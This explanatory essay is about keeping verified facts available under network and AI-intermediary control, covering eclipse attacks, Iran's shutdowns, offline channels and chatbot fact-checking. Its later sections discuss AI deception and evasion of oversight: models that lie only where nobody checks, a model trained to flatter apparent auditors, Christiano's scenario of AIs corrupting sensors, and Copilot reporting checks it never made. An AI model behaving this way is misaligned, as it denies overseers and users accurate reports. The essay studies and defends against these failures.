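An official count is much less dangerous if the body that produces it cannot stop others from counting. Argentina's false inflation index did the most damage to public knowledge when the government began to fine those who published competing figures. The law can require an electoral council or statistics agency to publish its underlying records, and can protect anyone who uses them to reach a different answer. Some disputes then stay open longer than they would under a final ruling, which is a real drawback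 after a close election.

Designers of AI assistants face the same choice. If every assistant had repeated only the Venezuelan electoral council's result, whoever controlled the council would have controlled every assistant's answer. An assistant that also reported that the station results were missing and linked to the tally sheets would have let its users add up the votes themselves.

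## Getting verified facts to people when networks and AI assistants are controlled

Publishing tally sheets online helps only people who can open the website. In March 2026 investigators concluded that an American missile had probably destroyed the school in Minab, but few people in Iran could read their findings, because the government had cut the country off from the internet. An adversary that controls every service people would use to look for evidence can also keep it from them when they are fully online.

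### How an eclipse attack works

Engineers know this kind of isolation from networks such as Bitcoin. No central server tells a Bitcoin user which payments have gone through. The user's computer, called a node, learns this from a few other nodes, its peers, and knows only what they pass on. Heilman, Kendler and colleagues (2015), in *Eclipse Attacks on Bitcoin’s Peer-to-Peer Network*, showed that an attacker with enough internet addresses can take over all of a node's connections. An eclipse attack works roughly like this:

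1. The attacker fills the victim's list of known addresses with addresses of the attacker's own machines.
2. When the victim's computer restarts, it picks its peers from that list.
3. If every peer belongs to the attacker, the attacker chooses what the victim learns, and could show a shopkeeper a payment that the rest of the network has rejected.

At the time, a node normally opened eight connections to other nodes. If the attacker's machines make up a share a of the list and the node chooses at random, the probability that all eight peers belong to the attacker is

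a⁸.

This is only 0.4% when a is 0.5, but 43% when a is 0.9. The attacker must also occupy the connections that other nodes open to the victim. One honest peer spoils the attack by passing on what the others hide.

Marcus, Heilman and Goldberg report in *Low-Resource Eclipse Attacks on Ethereum's Peer-to-Peer Network* that on Ethereum, another payment network, the attack needed only two machines, each with one internet address. One machine could pose as many peers, as in a Sybil attack.

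When one company owns a person's search engine, social feed and AI assistant, it can hide a story on all three at once. The person may feel that they have checked three times. Because the three services would agree, nothing would look wrong.

A node in a peer-to-peer network can defend itself by remembering a few peers that worked before and reconnecting to them after a restart. A reader can similarly save a radio frequency or a foreign friend's phone number before trouble starts. The channel doesn't need to carry much data, because a 64-character hash is enough to check a document of any length.

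### How Iran went offline

Most of Iran's international traffic passes through a gateway run by one state company. *Iran's January 2026 Internet Shutdown* (Aceto, Persico and Pescapè, 2026) reports that filtering there cut international traffic by about 90% during the war with Israel in June 2025. Millions of people still found partial ways around it. On 8 January 2026, during mass protests, the remaining traffic nearly stopped in a little over two hours. The authorities at first cut the domestic network and landlines too, so people had trouble contacting anyone even in the next town.

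In *A Multi-Perspective Study of the Internet Shutdown in Iran*, Sadeghi Jahromi and Jaskolka (2026) measured how many Iranian devices were visible from abroad. About 935,000 were visible before the January shutdown, which lasted until the 25th and cut that number by 98%. A second shutdown lasted 86 days, from 1 March to 26 May, and left 10,000 to 11,000 devices visible, about 1% of normal. Other monitors detected the second shutdown a day earlier, on the morning the war began.

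Two common measurements were misleading. Networks continually announce to each other which addresses they can reach. The gateway discarded data without withdrawing these announcements, so 80% to 88% of Iran's address blocks remained announced throughout, and anyone who watched only the announcements would have missed the blackout. After each shutdown ended, scans counted about 3.6 times the normal number of devices. Most of these devices did not exist, because equipment at the gateway was replying on behalf of addresses that had no device.

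When the connection returned in late January, traffic was at about a quarter of its earlier level, and users needed special tools to reach any service that wasn't approved. In a pilot scheme at the Tehran Chamber of Commerce, applicants for better access had to prove their identity in person and sign a pledge not to misuse the access. A coercive state may prefer this arrangement to a blackout because businesses can keep working and the state knows who is looking at foreign pages.

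### Why people doubted real warnings

False messages did additional harm during the June 2025 war. Alimardani and Rigot describe AI-generated emergency alerts and spoofed official messages that circulated alongside the state's own. Israel told residents of Tehran to evacuate, but some of its notices described the area vaguely or wrongly, and others came at night during the blackout. Many Iranians trusted neither government. Some assumed the authorities were inventing the death toll until they saw the damage themselves.

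Suppose a district has a 1 in 100 chance of a strike on a given night. A warning precedes 80% of strikes, and a false alarm occurs on 2% of quiet nights. A warning then has a likelihood ratio of 40 and raises the probability of a strike to 29%. If forgers raise false alarms to 40% of quiet nights, the ratio falls to about 2 and the probability to about 2%. Leaving home might still be wise at that risk, but few families can evacuate two nights in five.

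Digital signatures on alerts would stop most spoofing, and phones could store the public key in advance. Alerts on ordinary mobile networks generally aren't signed. In 2019 researchers at the University of Colorado Boulder estimated that four small transmitters could send a fake presidential alert to 90% of the phones in a 50,000-seat stadium. But a signature shows only who sent an alert, so it is little help to people who think the sender lies.

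### Five routes round a blockade

Some routes bring news in, while others can also carry evidence out.

| Route | Capacity | Delay | Cost to the user | How a state can block or trace it | Documented use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortwave radio | About 9,000 spoken words an hour, inwards only | Under a second | $20 to $50 for a receiver | Noise on the same frequency; listeners are hard to trace | BBC news for Ukraine and parts of Russia from March 2022 |
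| Satellite internet | Around 100 megabits a second, both ways | Under a tenth of a second | Hundreds of dollars, often more on the black market | Jamming; searches for dishes | Iran, January 2026 |
| Messages between nearby phones | Short texts | Seconds in a crowd, hours or days elsewhere | A free app | Jamming; police phones that join the network | Iran, January 2026 |
| Hand-carried drives | A terabyte or more per trip | Hours to weeks | A few dollars a copy | Searches and informers | Cuba's "weekly package" |
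| Travellers and family abroad | What a person can remember or carry | Minutes by phone, weeks across a border | A call or a ticket | Phone taps, border searches, threats to relatives | Jan Karski's journey to London in 1942 |

Shortwave signals bounce off the upper atmosphere and can travel thousands of kilometres, so the transmitter can be far beyond a coercer's reach. The Soviet Union jammed Western stations for decades but never silenced them everywhere.

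Activists have smuggled about 50,000 Starlink satellite terminals into Iran since 2022, according to Aceto and colleagues. That is one for every 1,800 people, though a household with a terminal can pass the news on. From 11 January, jamming destroyed up to 80% of the data packets in some areas. At 80% loss, each packet has to be sent five times on average, so a text message may get through where a video call fails. Starlink's owner can also cut off access. In 2025 Reuters reported that Elon Musk had ordered a shutdown of the service over part of Ukraine while its army was retaking territory there.

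The phone apps pass messages from phone to phone by Bluetooth. Noghteha, an Iranian app, had more than 72,000 downloads between 8 and 10 January. Even if all of them were in Iran, which is doubtful once the internet was down, that would be only one download for every 1,250 people. About 34 people in Tehran live within 30 metres of any given spot, so a user at home would usually have no other user in range. In a dense crowd, with one person per square metre, about two other users would be in range.

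Noghteha's code is secret, and researchers found serious security flaws in Bitchat, the app it copies. Neither has had an independent security audit. In Uganda, officials claimed to have blocked Bitchat during an internet shutdown that same month, but gave no details that outsiders could check.

Drives can carry far more. Cuba's weekly package is about a terabyte of films, programmes and software, which sellers copy from one hard disk to the next. That is equivalent to a steady 13 megabits a second. The people who compile it mostly leave out politics so that the authorities will tolerate it, which means they also control what information gets through.

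Travellers bring the slowest news, but they can answer questions about it. Karski, a courier for the Polish resistance, entered the Warsaw ghetto and then carried his account of the murder of Poland's Jews across occupied Europe. In 1943 he told it to Felix Frankfurter, a justice of the US Supreme Court, who replied that he was unable to believe him, though he did not think Karski was lying.

A fast route can be used to check documents that arrive by a slow one. A foreign radio station could read out the hash of a collection of documents in about two minutes. When couriers deliver the collection on a drive a week later, listeners can compare its hash with the broadcast one to check that nobody changed it along the way, without trusting any of the couriers. This fails if the adversary imitates the station and broadcasts a different hash, so the station should also sign its messages with a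 key that listeners obtained earlier.

### How AI assistants perform as fact-checkers

People with a working connection may ask an assistant whether a picture is real. In August 2025 Columbia's Tow Center gave seven chatbots ten genuine press photographs. CJR's *Why AI Models Are Bad at Verifying Photos* (2025) reports that only 14 of 280 answers (5%) correctly named the place, date and photographer. Naming the photographer is a demanding test, and the chatbots were better at identifying places. But each chatbot labelled at least one of the photographs as AI-generated, and one ChatGPT model did so for six of the ten.

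Most of the chatbots described the picture in words and then searched for those words, whereas an ordinary image search compares pictures directly. Grok misidentified a photograph of a flood in Valencia as Venice because someone in it was wearing a "Venice Beach" shirt. Copilot attributed a picture of the Myanmar earthquake to "John Smith" in Moscow and listed checks it had never made, including three image searches. Readers therefore can't rely on an assistant's account of how it checked something.

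In November 2025, an AFP story carried by RNZ (2025) described a fake protest picture that Google's Gemini had generated. When asked about the picture, Gemini identified it as genuine.

From February 2026, reporters at Full Fact put neutrally worded questions about doubtful claims to Grok, ChatGPT and three Gemini models just before publishing their own checks. They recorded 39 major errors in five months. Grok and a Gemini model classified a fake picture of an Iranian children's funeral as real, while another Gemini model labeled real footage of a market fire as AI-generated. Full Fact did not report the total number of questions, so the results don't give an error rate.

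OpenAI objected that the test used a developer connection instead of the ordinary app, and supplied links to posts instead of the pictures. Google said that the Gemini models were out of date and that its website debunked the same claims when Google retested them. But Google ran the retest after Full Fact had contacted it, when the assistant could probably find the published fact checks, so the retest doesn't show how Gemini would have answered on the first day.

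Suzgun and colleagues found that six chatbots correctly answered about 70% of questions about same-day news without multiple-choice options. A wrong correction can do more harm than an ordinary mistake. When Perplexity denied the capture of Maduro, it added that such claims probably came from misinformation. Columbia Journalism Review warns that answers like this may convince people who heard the truth that they were tricked. Newer models are now in use and may do much better.

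### Making an assistant's answer easier to check

Asking several assistants helps only if they make mistakes independently. In 12 of the 33 errors Full Fact lists from before it published its own articles, models from at least two companies gave the same wrong answer. The models had been trained on much of the same text and faced the same misleading post. Suzgun and colleagues also found similar mistakes in assistants from all four companies they tested, because searches for Hindi news led to the same kinds of English-language pages.

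Unrelated assistants use some different sources. Grok, for example, cited the BBC in 28.5% of its answers, while three other chatbots almost never did. Disagreement between assistants is therefore a useful warning, but agreement is less reassuring than it appears, especially after a fact check comes out. Several assistants corrected their answers by citing Full Fact, so someone who consulted all of them would still have only Full Fact's evidence.

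Another advantage of running a model on the reader's own computer is that no company can change its instructions overnight or see the reader's questions. But without web search the model has no information about recent events, so it would be more useful if the reader gave it documents from a radio broadcast or a drive, which it could translate and compare. It would still have any bias that its developer trained into it.

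Reliable evidence helps online assistants too. Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help* concludes that connecting a model to a curated database is currently the most promising approach to fact-checking. However, whoever curates the database could keep information from the assistant by leaving it out.

Links to original data let readers bypass the assistant only if readers open them. Suzgun and colleagues found no significant relationship between how often a chatbot cited sources and how often it was right. The most useful links lead to something readers can examine, such as a tally sheet or a satellite company's catalogue entry.

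Readers can also ask an assistant what would show that a claim is false. Marchal and colleagues include falsifiability among the properties that a trustworthy AI system should have. For the depot explosion, an assistant might answer that a satellite image from Tuesday showing the warehouse intact would refute the story. The reader can then look for that image elsewhere, even if the assistant is biased. Asking whether something happened is also safer than asking why, because a "why" question assumes that it did, and the most easily misled chatbot in Suzgun's study accepted false premises 64% of the time.

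### Eight weeks of covert persuasion

The owner of an assistant could also try to change people's views without their noticing. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested this with 3,160 American voters, who used a specially built chatbot for everyday tasks. After four ordinary weeks, the chatbot began to argue against some participants' views on universal basic income, a regular payment from the state to everyone, but only when the subject fitted naturally into the conversation. Two other groups kept an unmodified chatbot, and one of them had a single openly persuasive conversation at the end.

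Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, compared with 0.36 for the single open conversation. In a vote on the policy, these shifts would amount to about 1 and 21 percentage points, though the 1-point figure is too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

This was partly because the subject rarely came up. After five weeks only a third of the covert group had encountered it, so the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to everyone's home page. Even then, 40% of the group never encountered it. But even among people who did receive the arguments, the estimated effect was just 0.068 standard deviations. A passing remark is probably much less persuasive than a full discussion. Participants in the covert group also rated the chatbot as slightly more biased and were less willing to keep using it.

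This is good evidence that a few hidden instructions would not easily change political opinions. Velez and colleagues list ways a determined company might have a larger effect, such as training a model to persuade or feeding it biased sources. But they expect even smaller effects on more polarised issues.

Control over factual news works differently. Someone who asks whether a depot exploded has already raised the subject, so the assistant doesn't have to wait for an opening. It can give a false death toll in two words, without an argument that might sound biased. It can also leave the explosion out of a news summary, and a user who has never heard of it has no existing view to defend. A gatekeeper would also control most of the alternative sources, whereas the participants in the experiment could read anything they liked.

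*AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to testing beliefs about facts. The researchers had 3,996 Americans talk with an AI model about a conspiracy theory they were unsure of. Models instructed to promote the theory substantially increased belief in it, and people who talked to them then trusted AI more than people whose model had argued against the theory. Later corrections reversed the effect, and one model, GPT-5.2, almost always refused to promote the theories. But a gatekeeper could block the corrections, and a company that wanted to mislead people could train its model not to refuse.

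Velez and colleagues point out that covert influence must show up in a chatbot's answers, so outside auditors could detect it. But the chatbot's owner might recognise the auditors and have it answer them honestly, much as a dishonest log operator can show different histories to different readers. Ordinary users would then have to compare the answers they get with those that people elsewhere get.

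### Code words and keys exchanged in person

A relative's voice on a call from abroad used to be good evidence of who was speaking. AI can now imitate a voice from a short recording, and can also imitate faces on live video. In early 2024, an employee of the engineering company Arup in Hong Kong transferred about $25 million after a video meeting with faked colleagues.

Two people can still confirm each other's identity with a secret they agreed on face to face. Later in 2024 someone imitating the voice of Ferrari's chief executive called one of the company's managers. The manager asked which book the chief executive had recommended a few days earlier, and the caller hung up. The FBI now advises families to agree on a secret word. An impostor has one chance in 7,776 of guessing a word picked at random from a list of 7,776, and about one in 60 million of guessing two. Anyone listening to the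 call learns the word, so people who expect surveillance need a list of words, each used only once. They can also agree on a different word that means "someone is forcing me to say this".

Code words can also show a stranger that someone is in touch with a distant institution. During the Second World War, British agents in occupied France sometimes let a contact who doubted them choose a phrase. When the BBC read it out in an evening broadcast, the contact knew that the agent was in touch with London.

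For longer exchanges, people can compare encryption keys when they meet. The messaging app Signal displays a 60-digit number for each pair of users, and the two can compare it by scanning each other's screens. If the numbers match, nobody has placed a false key between them. The check protects later messages even on a network the adversary controls, unless the adversary gets into one of the phones.

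### Whether people use the tools they have

Most people don't check carefully, even when they can. In a 2016 laboratory test of Signal, 21 of 28 participants failed to compare their keys correctly. In a Stanford University study, 3,446 American high-school students watched an anonymous video that claimed to show ballot stuffing in the United States. They could search the internet freely, but about half called the video strong evidence of fraud, and only three found that the footage came from Russia.

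Labels that require no effort don't always change minds either. *Slapping an “AI-generated” label on political messages* (Hedrih, 2026) describes an experiment in which more than 1,500 Americans read arguments about public policy. Some were told that AI wrote the arguments, and others that a human expert did. Most believed the labels, but the arguments were equally persuasive either way. This may be reasonable, since an argument can be sound whoever wrote it. A label on a fake photograph could matter more, because a photograph is evidence only if a camera took it.

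A society doesn't need everyone to check. If each person had the same chance of tracing the video as the students did, 3 in 3,446, there would be a 58% chance that at least one person in a town of 1,000 would trace it. In a town of 10,000, the chance would be over 99.9%. The rest of the town would still have to hear what that person found and believe them.

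## Which channels would survive a powerful adversary, and what would have to be built

An adversary can block a verification channel, so that genuine evidence never reaches people, or falsify it, so that they receive false evidence. A channel may resist one but not the other. A government can cut off the seismometers in its own country within minutes, but it can't easily make stations in Norway and Japan record an explosion that never happened.

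### Seven channels against four adversaries

The forger only fabricates, the gatekeeper also controls what most people see, the coercer also gives orders, and the infiltrator also alters instruments and keys. The table shows what each adversary achieves against each channel.

| Channel | Forger | Gatekeeper | Coercer | Infiltrator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signed media | Rarely succeeds: a false signature needs a key or a flawed camera | Blocks: platforms delete the credentials | Also falsifies: an authority issues a certificate in a false name | Falsifies: a stolen key can sign anything |
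| Public logs | Fails: nobody can backdate an entry under a published root | Blocks for most readers, but saved roots still expose changes | Shows readers different versions, unless witnesses in rival countries refuse to sign | Falsifies new entries but not old ones |
| Passive instruments | Fails: a fake signal must match stations in many countries | Blocks public access, though specialists still get the data | Blocks stations at home but not abroad | Falsifies small events that only one station records |
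| Satellites | Rarely succeeds: other suppliers' archives expose the fake | Blocks for most readers | Blocks wherever its orders or requests carry weight, as in 2026 | Falsifies one supplier's images, which a rival's may expose |
| Open-source investigation | Sometimes succeeds, with a consistent set of fakes | Blocks: hides the records that would contradict a fake | Blocks: frightened witnesses stop filming | Falsifies the records that investigators compare |
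| Duplicate counts | Fails: it would need thousands of matching receipts | Blocks online, but paper copies pass from hand to hand | Blocks in part: arrests deter observers | Falsifies electronic totals but not paper receipts |
| Personal contact | Fails if people have agreed a code word | Blocks calls but not meetings | Blocks in part: threats silence relatives | Falsifies calls through hacked phones, but not meetings |

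Blocking evidence usually takes less power than falsifying it. A gatekeeper can hide evidence from almost every channel, but it can't change a seismogram or a signed tally sheet. Personal contact is the most resilient channel, although it carries little information and reaches few people. Open-source investigation does badly against the stronger adversaries because it relies on evidence from the other channels.

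The coercer's success depends on where it can give orders. If it could do so in every country, the remaining evidence would be what people had seen for themselves, the paper records they had kept and the hashes they had saved.

Blocking is also easier to notice when people expect data at fixed times, as when several Russian monitoring stations stopped sending data in 2019. CTBTO (2025) describes donated software that helps experts quickly spot weak stations and gaps in their data. A missing video from a passer-by is harder to notice because nobody expects it at a particular time.

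### What 300 random checks can catch

People can also test an AI intermediary directly, by checking a sample of its claims against independent evidence. If a share f of the claims is false and the checkers pick n claims at random, the probability that they find at least one false claim is

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ.

If 1% of the intermediary's claims are false, checking 300 randomly chosen claims has a 95% chance (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰) of finding at least one false claim. That chance is practically the same whether the intermediary makes a million claims a day or a billion. If 0.1% of the claims are false, 300 checks have a 26% chance of finding one, and a 95% chance requires about 3,000 checks. In general, a 95% chance requires roughly 3/f checks, where f is the fraction of claims that are false.

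A false claim doesn't prove that anybody lied. The most accurate model in the NewsBench study of May 2026 made false claims at a rate of 0.85%, so 300 checks would find two or three on average even if nobody had interfered. The direction of the errors is better evidence of interference. Suppose checkers find 20 errors about disputes in which the intermediary's owner has a stake, and 17 of them favour the owner. If accidental errors were equally likely to go either way, 17 or more would favour the owner in about one of every 780 such samples.

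### Lies told only where nobody can check

The formula assumes that a check is as likely to land on one false claim as on another. If an intermediary lies only where nobody can check, each check has no chance of finding a lie, and 1 − (1 − 0)ⁿ is zero however large n is. After a million checks the intermediary would have a perfect record, which would make people more likely to believe its lies.

Volkswagen cheated emissions tests in a similar way. Until 2015 it sold diesel cars whose software detected the official test and switched on the full pollution controls only during it. Researchers at West Virginia University found the discrepancy between test and road emissions by driving the cars on ordinary roads with portable instruments.

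Some language models already give false answers on selected topics. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (Casademunt, Cywiński et al., 2026) studied Qwen3 models, which their Chinese developer trained to censor politically sensitive subjects. The models often made false statements about the Tiananmen protests or the treatment of Uyghurs but occasionally answered correctly, so they evidently had the information. If one question in 10,000 concerned such subjects, 300 random checks would have a 3% chance of including one. Similar falsehoods about a closed military zone would be hard for anyone to check, whereas people outside China can easily check these facts.

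Let c be the probability that someone checks a particular claim well enough to expose a lie. A liar who knows these probabilities will choose the claims with the lowest c, so the average matters less than the minimum. Suppose also that an undiscovered lie gains the liar G, while discovery costs P, mostly in lost trust. The lie pays on average if (1 − c)G is greater than cP, so deterring it requires

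c > G / (G + P).

If an adversary would lose 99 times as much from being caught as it would gain from a successful lie, any chance of exposure above 1% is enough to deter it. If the lie could decide an election, the gain might equal the loss, and the chance of exposure would have to exceed 50%. An adversary that expects to be in control before anyone finds out has almost nothing to lose, so checks may expose it but won't deter it.

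Checks therefore have to be unpredictable and have to reach distant and costly facts. One way to run them is as follows:

1. The checkers record the intermediary's answers and put their hashes in a public log.
2. A public random number, such as one from dice rolled in front of witnesses, then selects the claims to check. The intermediary can't know in advance which claims it must get right.
3. Many of the questions come from ordinary users' accounts, because an intermediary may treat auditors differently. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, trained a model to praise the work of anyone who appeared to be a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, while giving everyone else balanced feedback.
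4. A fixed share of the checks goes to remote places and closed institutions, and more go to claims with high stakes.

The fourth rule is expensive. If 270 checks take desk work at $20 each and 30 require travel at $2,000 each, the total is $65,400, and the 30 remote checks account for 92% of it. Anyone trying to save money would be tempted to cut the remote checks, which are the ones most likely to expose a selective liar.

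Some facts can only be checked later, when an archive opens or a witness emigrates. If the AI's earlier answers were logged, people can then expose a lie, but only by comparing those answers with the new evidence.

### The vault that looks safe on camera

Alignment research, which tries to make AI systems do what people intend, has studied an extreme version of this problem. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, imagine a vault that holds a diamond. An AI operates the vault's defences in ways too complicated for its owners to follow, and the owners watch through a camera. The AI works like this:

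1. A prediction model takes what the camera has shown so far and a possible plan of action, and predicts what the camera will show next.
2. People judge which of the predicted videos look good, and a second model learns to imitate their judgement.
3. The AI searches through many plans and carries out the one whose predicted video gets the best rating.

Some plans keep the diamond safe, while others let a thief take it but leave a fake behind or tamper with the camera, so the video looks just as good. To predict that video correctly, the model must have represented the tampering somewhere in its calculations. The problem is how to get that information out of the model.

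More cameras would help, and Christiano and colleagues favour many independent sensors. But they don't want to depend on sensors, because a sufficiently capable system might fool all of them. They also think it dangerous to need ever more sensors to protect the diamond from the AI that is supposed to guard it.

"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" discusses adding a "reporter", a part of the model that answers questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" People can train it only on cases where they know the answer, and two different kinds of reporter would do equally well on those cases. A "direct translator" would report what the model has worked out, while a "human simulator" would give the answer that a person watching the diamond on video would believe. Their answers would differ when tampering was too clever for people to notice. If the people who supplied the training answers made mistakes,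 the human simulator would even score better, because it would copy the mistakes.

Like the selective liar, a human simulator is right wherever people can check and wrong where they can't. But ordinary training could produce a human simulator by accident, and its owners might be as misled as everyone else.

### A world of corrupted sensors

*Another (outer) alignment failure story* (Christiano, 2021) extends the problem from one vault to the whole world. AI systems run factories, armies and investment funds that people no longer understand, so people judge them by results. Early frauds are easy to spot. A factory colludes with the auditors who value its output. In a war game, drones let the enemy take a city while false messages from the city report that all is well.

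People take sensible precautions, such as auditing the auditors, adding satellites, and installing so many cameras that a hundred others would record anyone tampering with one. The AI systems learn to avoid anything that might later look suspicious. But machines gradually come to build and run the sensors, the communications and the systems that hold wrongdoers to account. Eventually the machines corrupt or destroy the sensors so completely that no report shows a problem, and they replace the data used to train AI with images of good news.

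The hundreds of cameras in Christiano's story all fail because the same machines build and maintain them. People can't fix this by building better sensors because they no longer understand the ones they have. To avoid this, a society would need to keep some instruments simple enough for people to build, open and repair without AI.

Christiano wrote that the story assumed a harder alignment problem, a more competent society and a worse outcome than he expected, with each assumption at perhaps the 10th to 20th percentile. He thought the story would be much less frightening if progress were slower, because people would have more time to solve the problem. He also suspected that a real society would fall into disorder earlier, with AI systems openly committing fraud.

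### Whether an AI can be made to report what it knows

In 2021 Christiano and colleagues hoped for significant progress on eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) within a year. Alignment Research Center's *Prizes for ELK proposals* then invited outsiders to suggest solutions and called the problem unsolved in the worst case. A follow-up, Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, aimed to distinguish a model's prediction that a diamond will stay in place from a prediction that it will only appear to.

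*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) defines an honest answer as the one the AI considers most probable, and proves that no training method based only on feedback about an AI's behaviour can guarantee honesty, even if all the feedback is correct. Suppose one AI gives its own best guess and another gives the answer its evaluator would accept. If the evaluator makes no mistakes during training, the two may behave identically, so the feedback gives no basis for preferring the honest one. They differ later, on questions the evaluator would get wrong. If the evaluator makes mistakes during training that the AI can learn to predict, every fully capable AI will learn to copy the evaluator.

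The proof shows that training may produce a dishonest AI, but not how likely this is. It also doesn't rule out methods that look inside the model.

Lie detectors for language models are one such method, but they are still unreliable. Cooney and colleagues, at the UK's AI Security Institute, tested four detectors on 31 models that had been told to lie and 13 models trained to hide something, such as a belief about the user's gender. They measured balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers passed. Guessing would score 0.5 on this measure.

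The three detectors that didn't read the models' written reasoning scored between 0.81 and 0.85 on models told to lie, but between 0.50 and 0.65 on the trained models. A fourth, which read the reasoning, scored 0.82, partly because the researchers had chosen models whose reasoning revealed the hidden belief. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) tested eight detectors on models playing characters with false beliefs and also reports failures.

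Suppose a detector catches 65% of lies and wrongly flags 35% of honest answers. A flag multiplies the odds of a lie by about 1.9. If one answer in 100 is a lie, a flagged answer has less than a 2% chance of being a lie.

The results for censored Chinese models were more encouraging. Casademunt and colleagues found that asking a model whether its own answer was false detected falsehoods almost as well as asking an uncensored model. Showing the model truthful answers to other questions, or having it continue a text rather than chat, also drew out more facts. But no technique removed every false answer, and some required access to the model's internal numbers, which most leading companies keep secret. Nobody can yet certify that an AI intermediary reports what it has worked out, so a society still needs evidence from outside the AI.

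### Why a worldwide deception might fail anyway

A large lie is hard to keep consistent. Yudkowsky (2008), in *Entangled Truths, Contagious Lies*, argues that facts are closely connected, so a lie about one often requires lies about others. Someone who invents a business trip may soon have to invent a client and explain why the boss can't come to the phone. By the spot-check formula, a false story that touches 300 other facts, each with an independent 1% chance of exposing it, has a 95% chance of being exposed.

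A reader of the essay objected that many lies survive because nobody cares enough to check them. AI also makes it easier to keep a lie consistent, since a machine can keep track of thousands of invented details. Hiding an event is easier than inventing one, because an invented battle needs casualties, wreckage and grieving families, while a hidden arrest may only require a few people to stay silent. A gatekeeper could also give each reader a different but internally consistent version, and the contradictions would show only when readers compared them.

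Leaks are another danger for the deceiver. Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, estimates the probability that at least one of N conspirators exposes a secret within t years as

L = 1 − e^(−φt), where φ = 1 − (1 − p)^N,

and p is each person's chance of leaking in a year. He estimated p from secrets that had come out, such as the American mass surveillance that Edward Snowden revealed in 2013. That secret lasted about six years among at most 30,000 people, which gives a p of about 4 in a million. With this value, keeping the risk below 5% allows at most 2,521 people for five years, 1,257 for ten or 125 for a century. Grimes (2016), in *Correction*, later fixed the formula for groups whose size changes, but the version for a constant group stands.

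These data exclude secrets that never came out, so they make leaks look more likely than they are. Grimes partly compensated by counting whole agencies as conspirators, although most of their staff knew nothing.

The more serious limitation for AI is that Grimes's model counts only people, and automation could remove most of the people who might talk. If ten people could direct AI systems to do work that once took thousands, the formula would put the risk of exposure over five years at 0.02%. Even with Grimes's highest estimate of p, from a scandal at the FBI's forensic laboratory, the risk would be about 1.2%. The AI itself might leak, as the censored models do when someone questions them in the right way, but a gatekeeper could stop outsiders from questioning it.

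Rival AI systems might also expose one another's censorship, but competition between companies under the same government isn't enough. Casademunt and colleagues report the same kind of censorship in models from three Chinese developers, Qwen, DeepSeek and MiniMax. Models from other countries answer the same questions correctly. Rivalry between states therefore protects readers better here, if they can access foreign models.

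The rivals also need separate evidence, since ten assistants reading the same false feed are no better than one. People must be able to judge an accusation too. In Christiano's story, some AI auditors always report no problem, while others always report one but can't demonstrate it in a way people understand. A rival's warning is most useful when it points to something a person can examine, such as a tally sheet or a seismogram.

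These arguments apply most strongly to a long deception about a large event in a world with several centres of power. They are much weaker when the lie is brief, the event is small or the adversary has no rivals.

### What would have to be built

Each part of a minimum infrastructure follows from one of these weaknesses:

1. Instruments that sign raw data at the source. Seismometers, radiation monitors and fixed cameras would number and sign each record before it reached any AI system, so that missing records left gaps. Inspectors would open a random sample of the devices every year, because a signature can't reveal a corrupted sensor. Closed states sometimes accept such instruments. Embassy of Turkmenistan in Austria's *Delegation of Turkmenistan Participates in the 65th Session* describes a seismic station in that country which belongs to the nuclear test monitoring network and which foreign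 experts were due to visit for maintenance.
2. Copies under rival jurisdictions. At least three archives would hold the data, in countries that rarely take orders from one another. The nuclear test network produces about 11 terabytes of data a year, which fits on one large hard disk, so universities and hobbyists could keep copies too.
3. Public logs that readers compare. The operators would publish the root of each log by radio and in print, and witnesses in rival countries would sign it.
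4. Guaranteed access to imagery. Satellite companies would deposit every image, in encrypted form, as soon as they received it. Nine trustees in different countries would each hold part of the key, and any five could unlock the image after two weeks. A government could still delay an image to protect its troops, but it would have to stop five of the trustees to hide it permanently.
5. Paid local observers. People who live near possible events can see what satellites miss. They would need pay from several sources, protection for their identities and help if the authorities arrested them.
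6. Offline distribution. Shortwave radio would carry short bulletins and hashes, and couriers would bring the full records on drives.
7. Regular drills. Teams would practise finding out about a real but harmless event, such as a quarry blast, without AI assistants or the internet.

Some of the evidence should also stay hidden from the AI systems. *Some Hacky ELK Ideas* proposes withholding whole kinds of data from the AI, and notes that this works best when faking the withheld data takes separate work from faking the rest. For example, a station could store some of its air filters unmeasured, and a laboratory could test a few at random months later. An AI that had invented a nuclear accident would have to fake the radioactivity in those filters as well as the readings in the database.

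The laws behind this system matter as much as the equipment. A government that can order the trustees to destroy their keys, or arrest anyone who owns a radio, could still defeat much of the system within its own borders.

### What it might cost

Only two of the estimates below are based on the budgets of comparable organisations. CTBTO's *The Organization* gives the test ban organisation's 2026 budget as $139.31 million, and the Internet Archive spends roughly $30 million a year. The other estimates are assumed quantities multiplied by assumed prices.

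| Component | Basis for the estimate | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| Signed instruments | A second network as expensive as the test ban organisation | $139 million |
| Copies in rival countries | Three archives, each with the Internet Archive's budget | $90 million |
| Public logs | 15 witnesses and a staff of monitors | $10 million |
| Imagery | 300 sharp images a day at $500 each | $55 million |
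| Local observers | 2,000 people at $20,000, plus 50% for training and management | $60 million |
| Offline distribution | Airtime, drives and a million $30 radios that last five years | $26 million |
| Drills | 20 a year at $500,000 | $10 million |
| Total | | $390 million |

The total could easily be wrong by a factor of two. It is about five cents a year for each person on Earth, and about 11% of the UN's regular budget for 2026, as reported in IISD's *UN's USD 3.45 Billion Budget for 2026 Reflects Deep Cuts*. It assumes that satellite companies agree to sell their images. If they refused and the system needed its own satellites, a programme the size of the EU's Copernicus would more than triple the total. The EU set aside about €5.4 billion for Copernicus for 2021 to 2027, or nearly €800 million a year.

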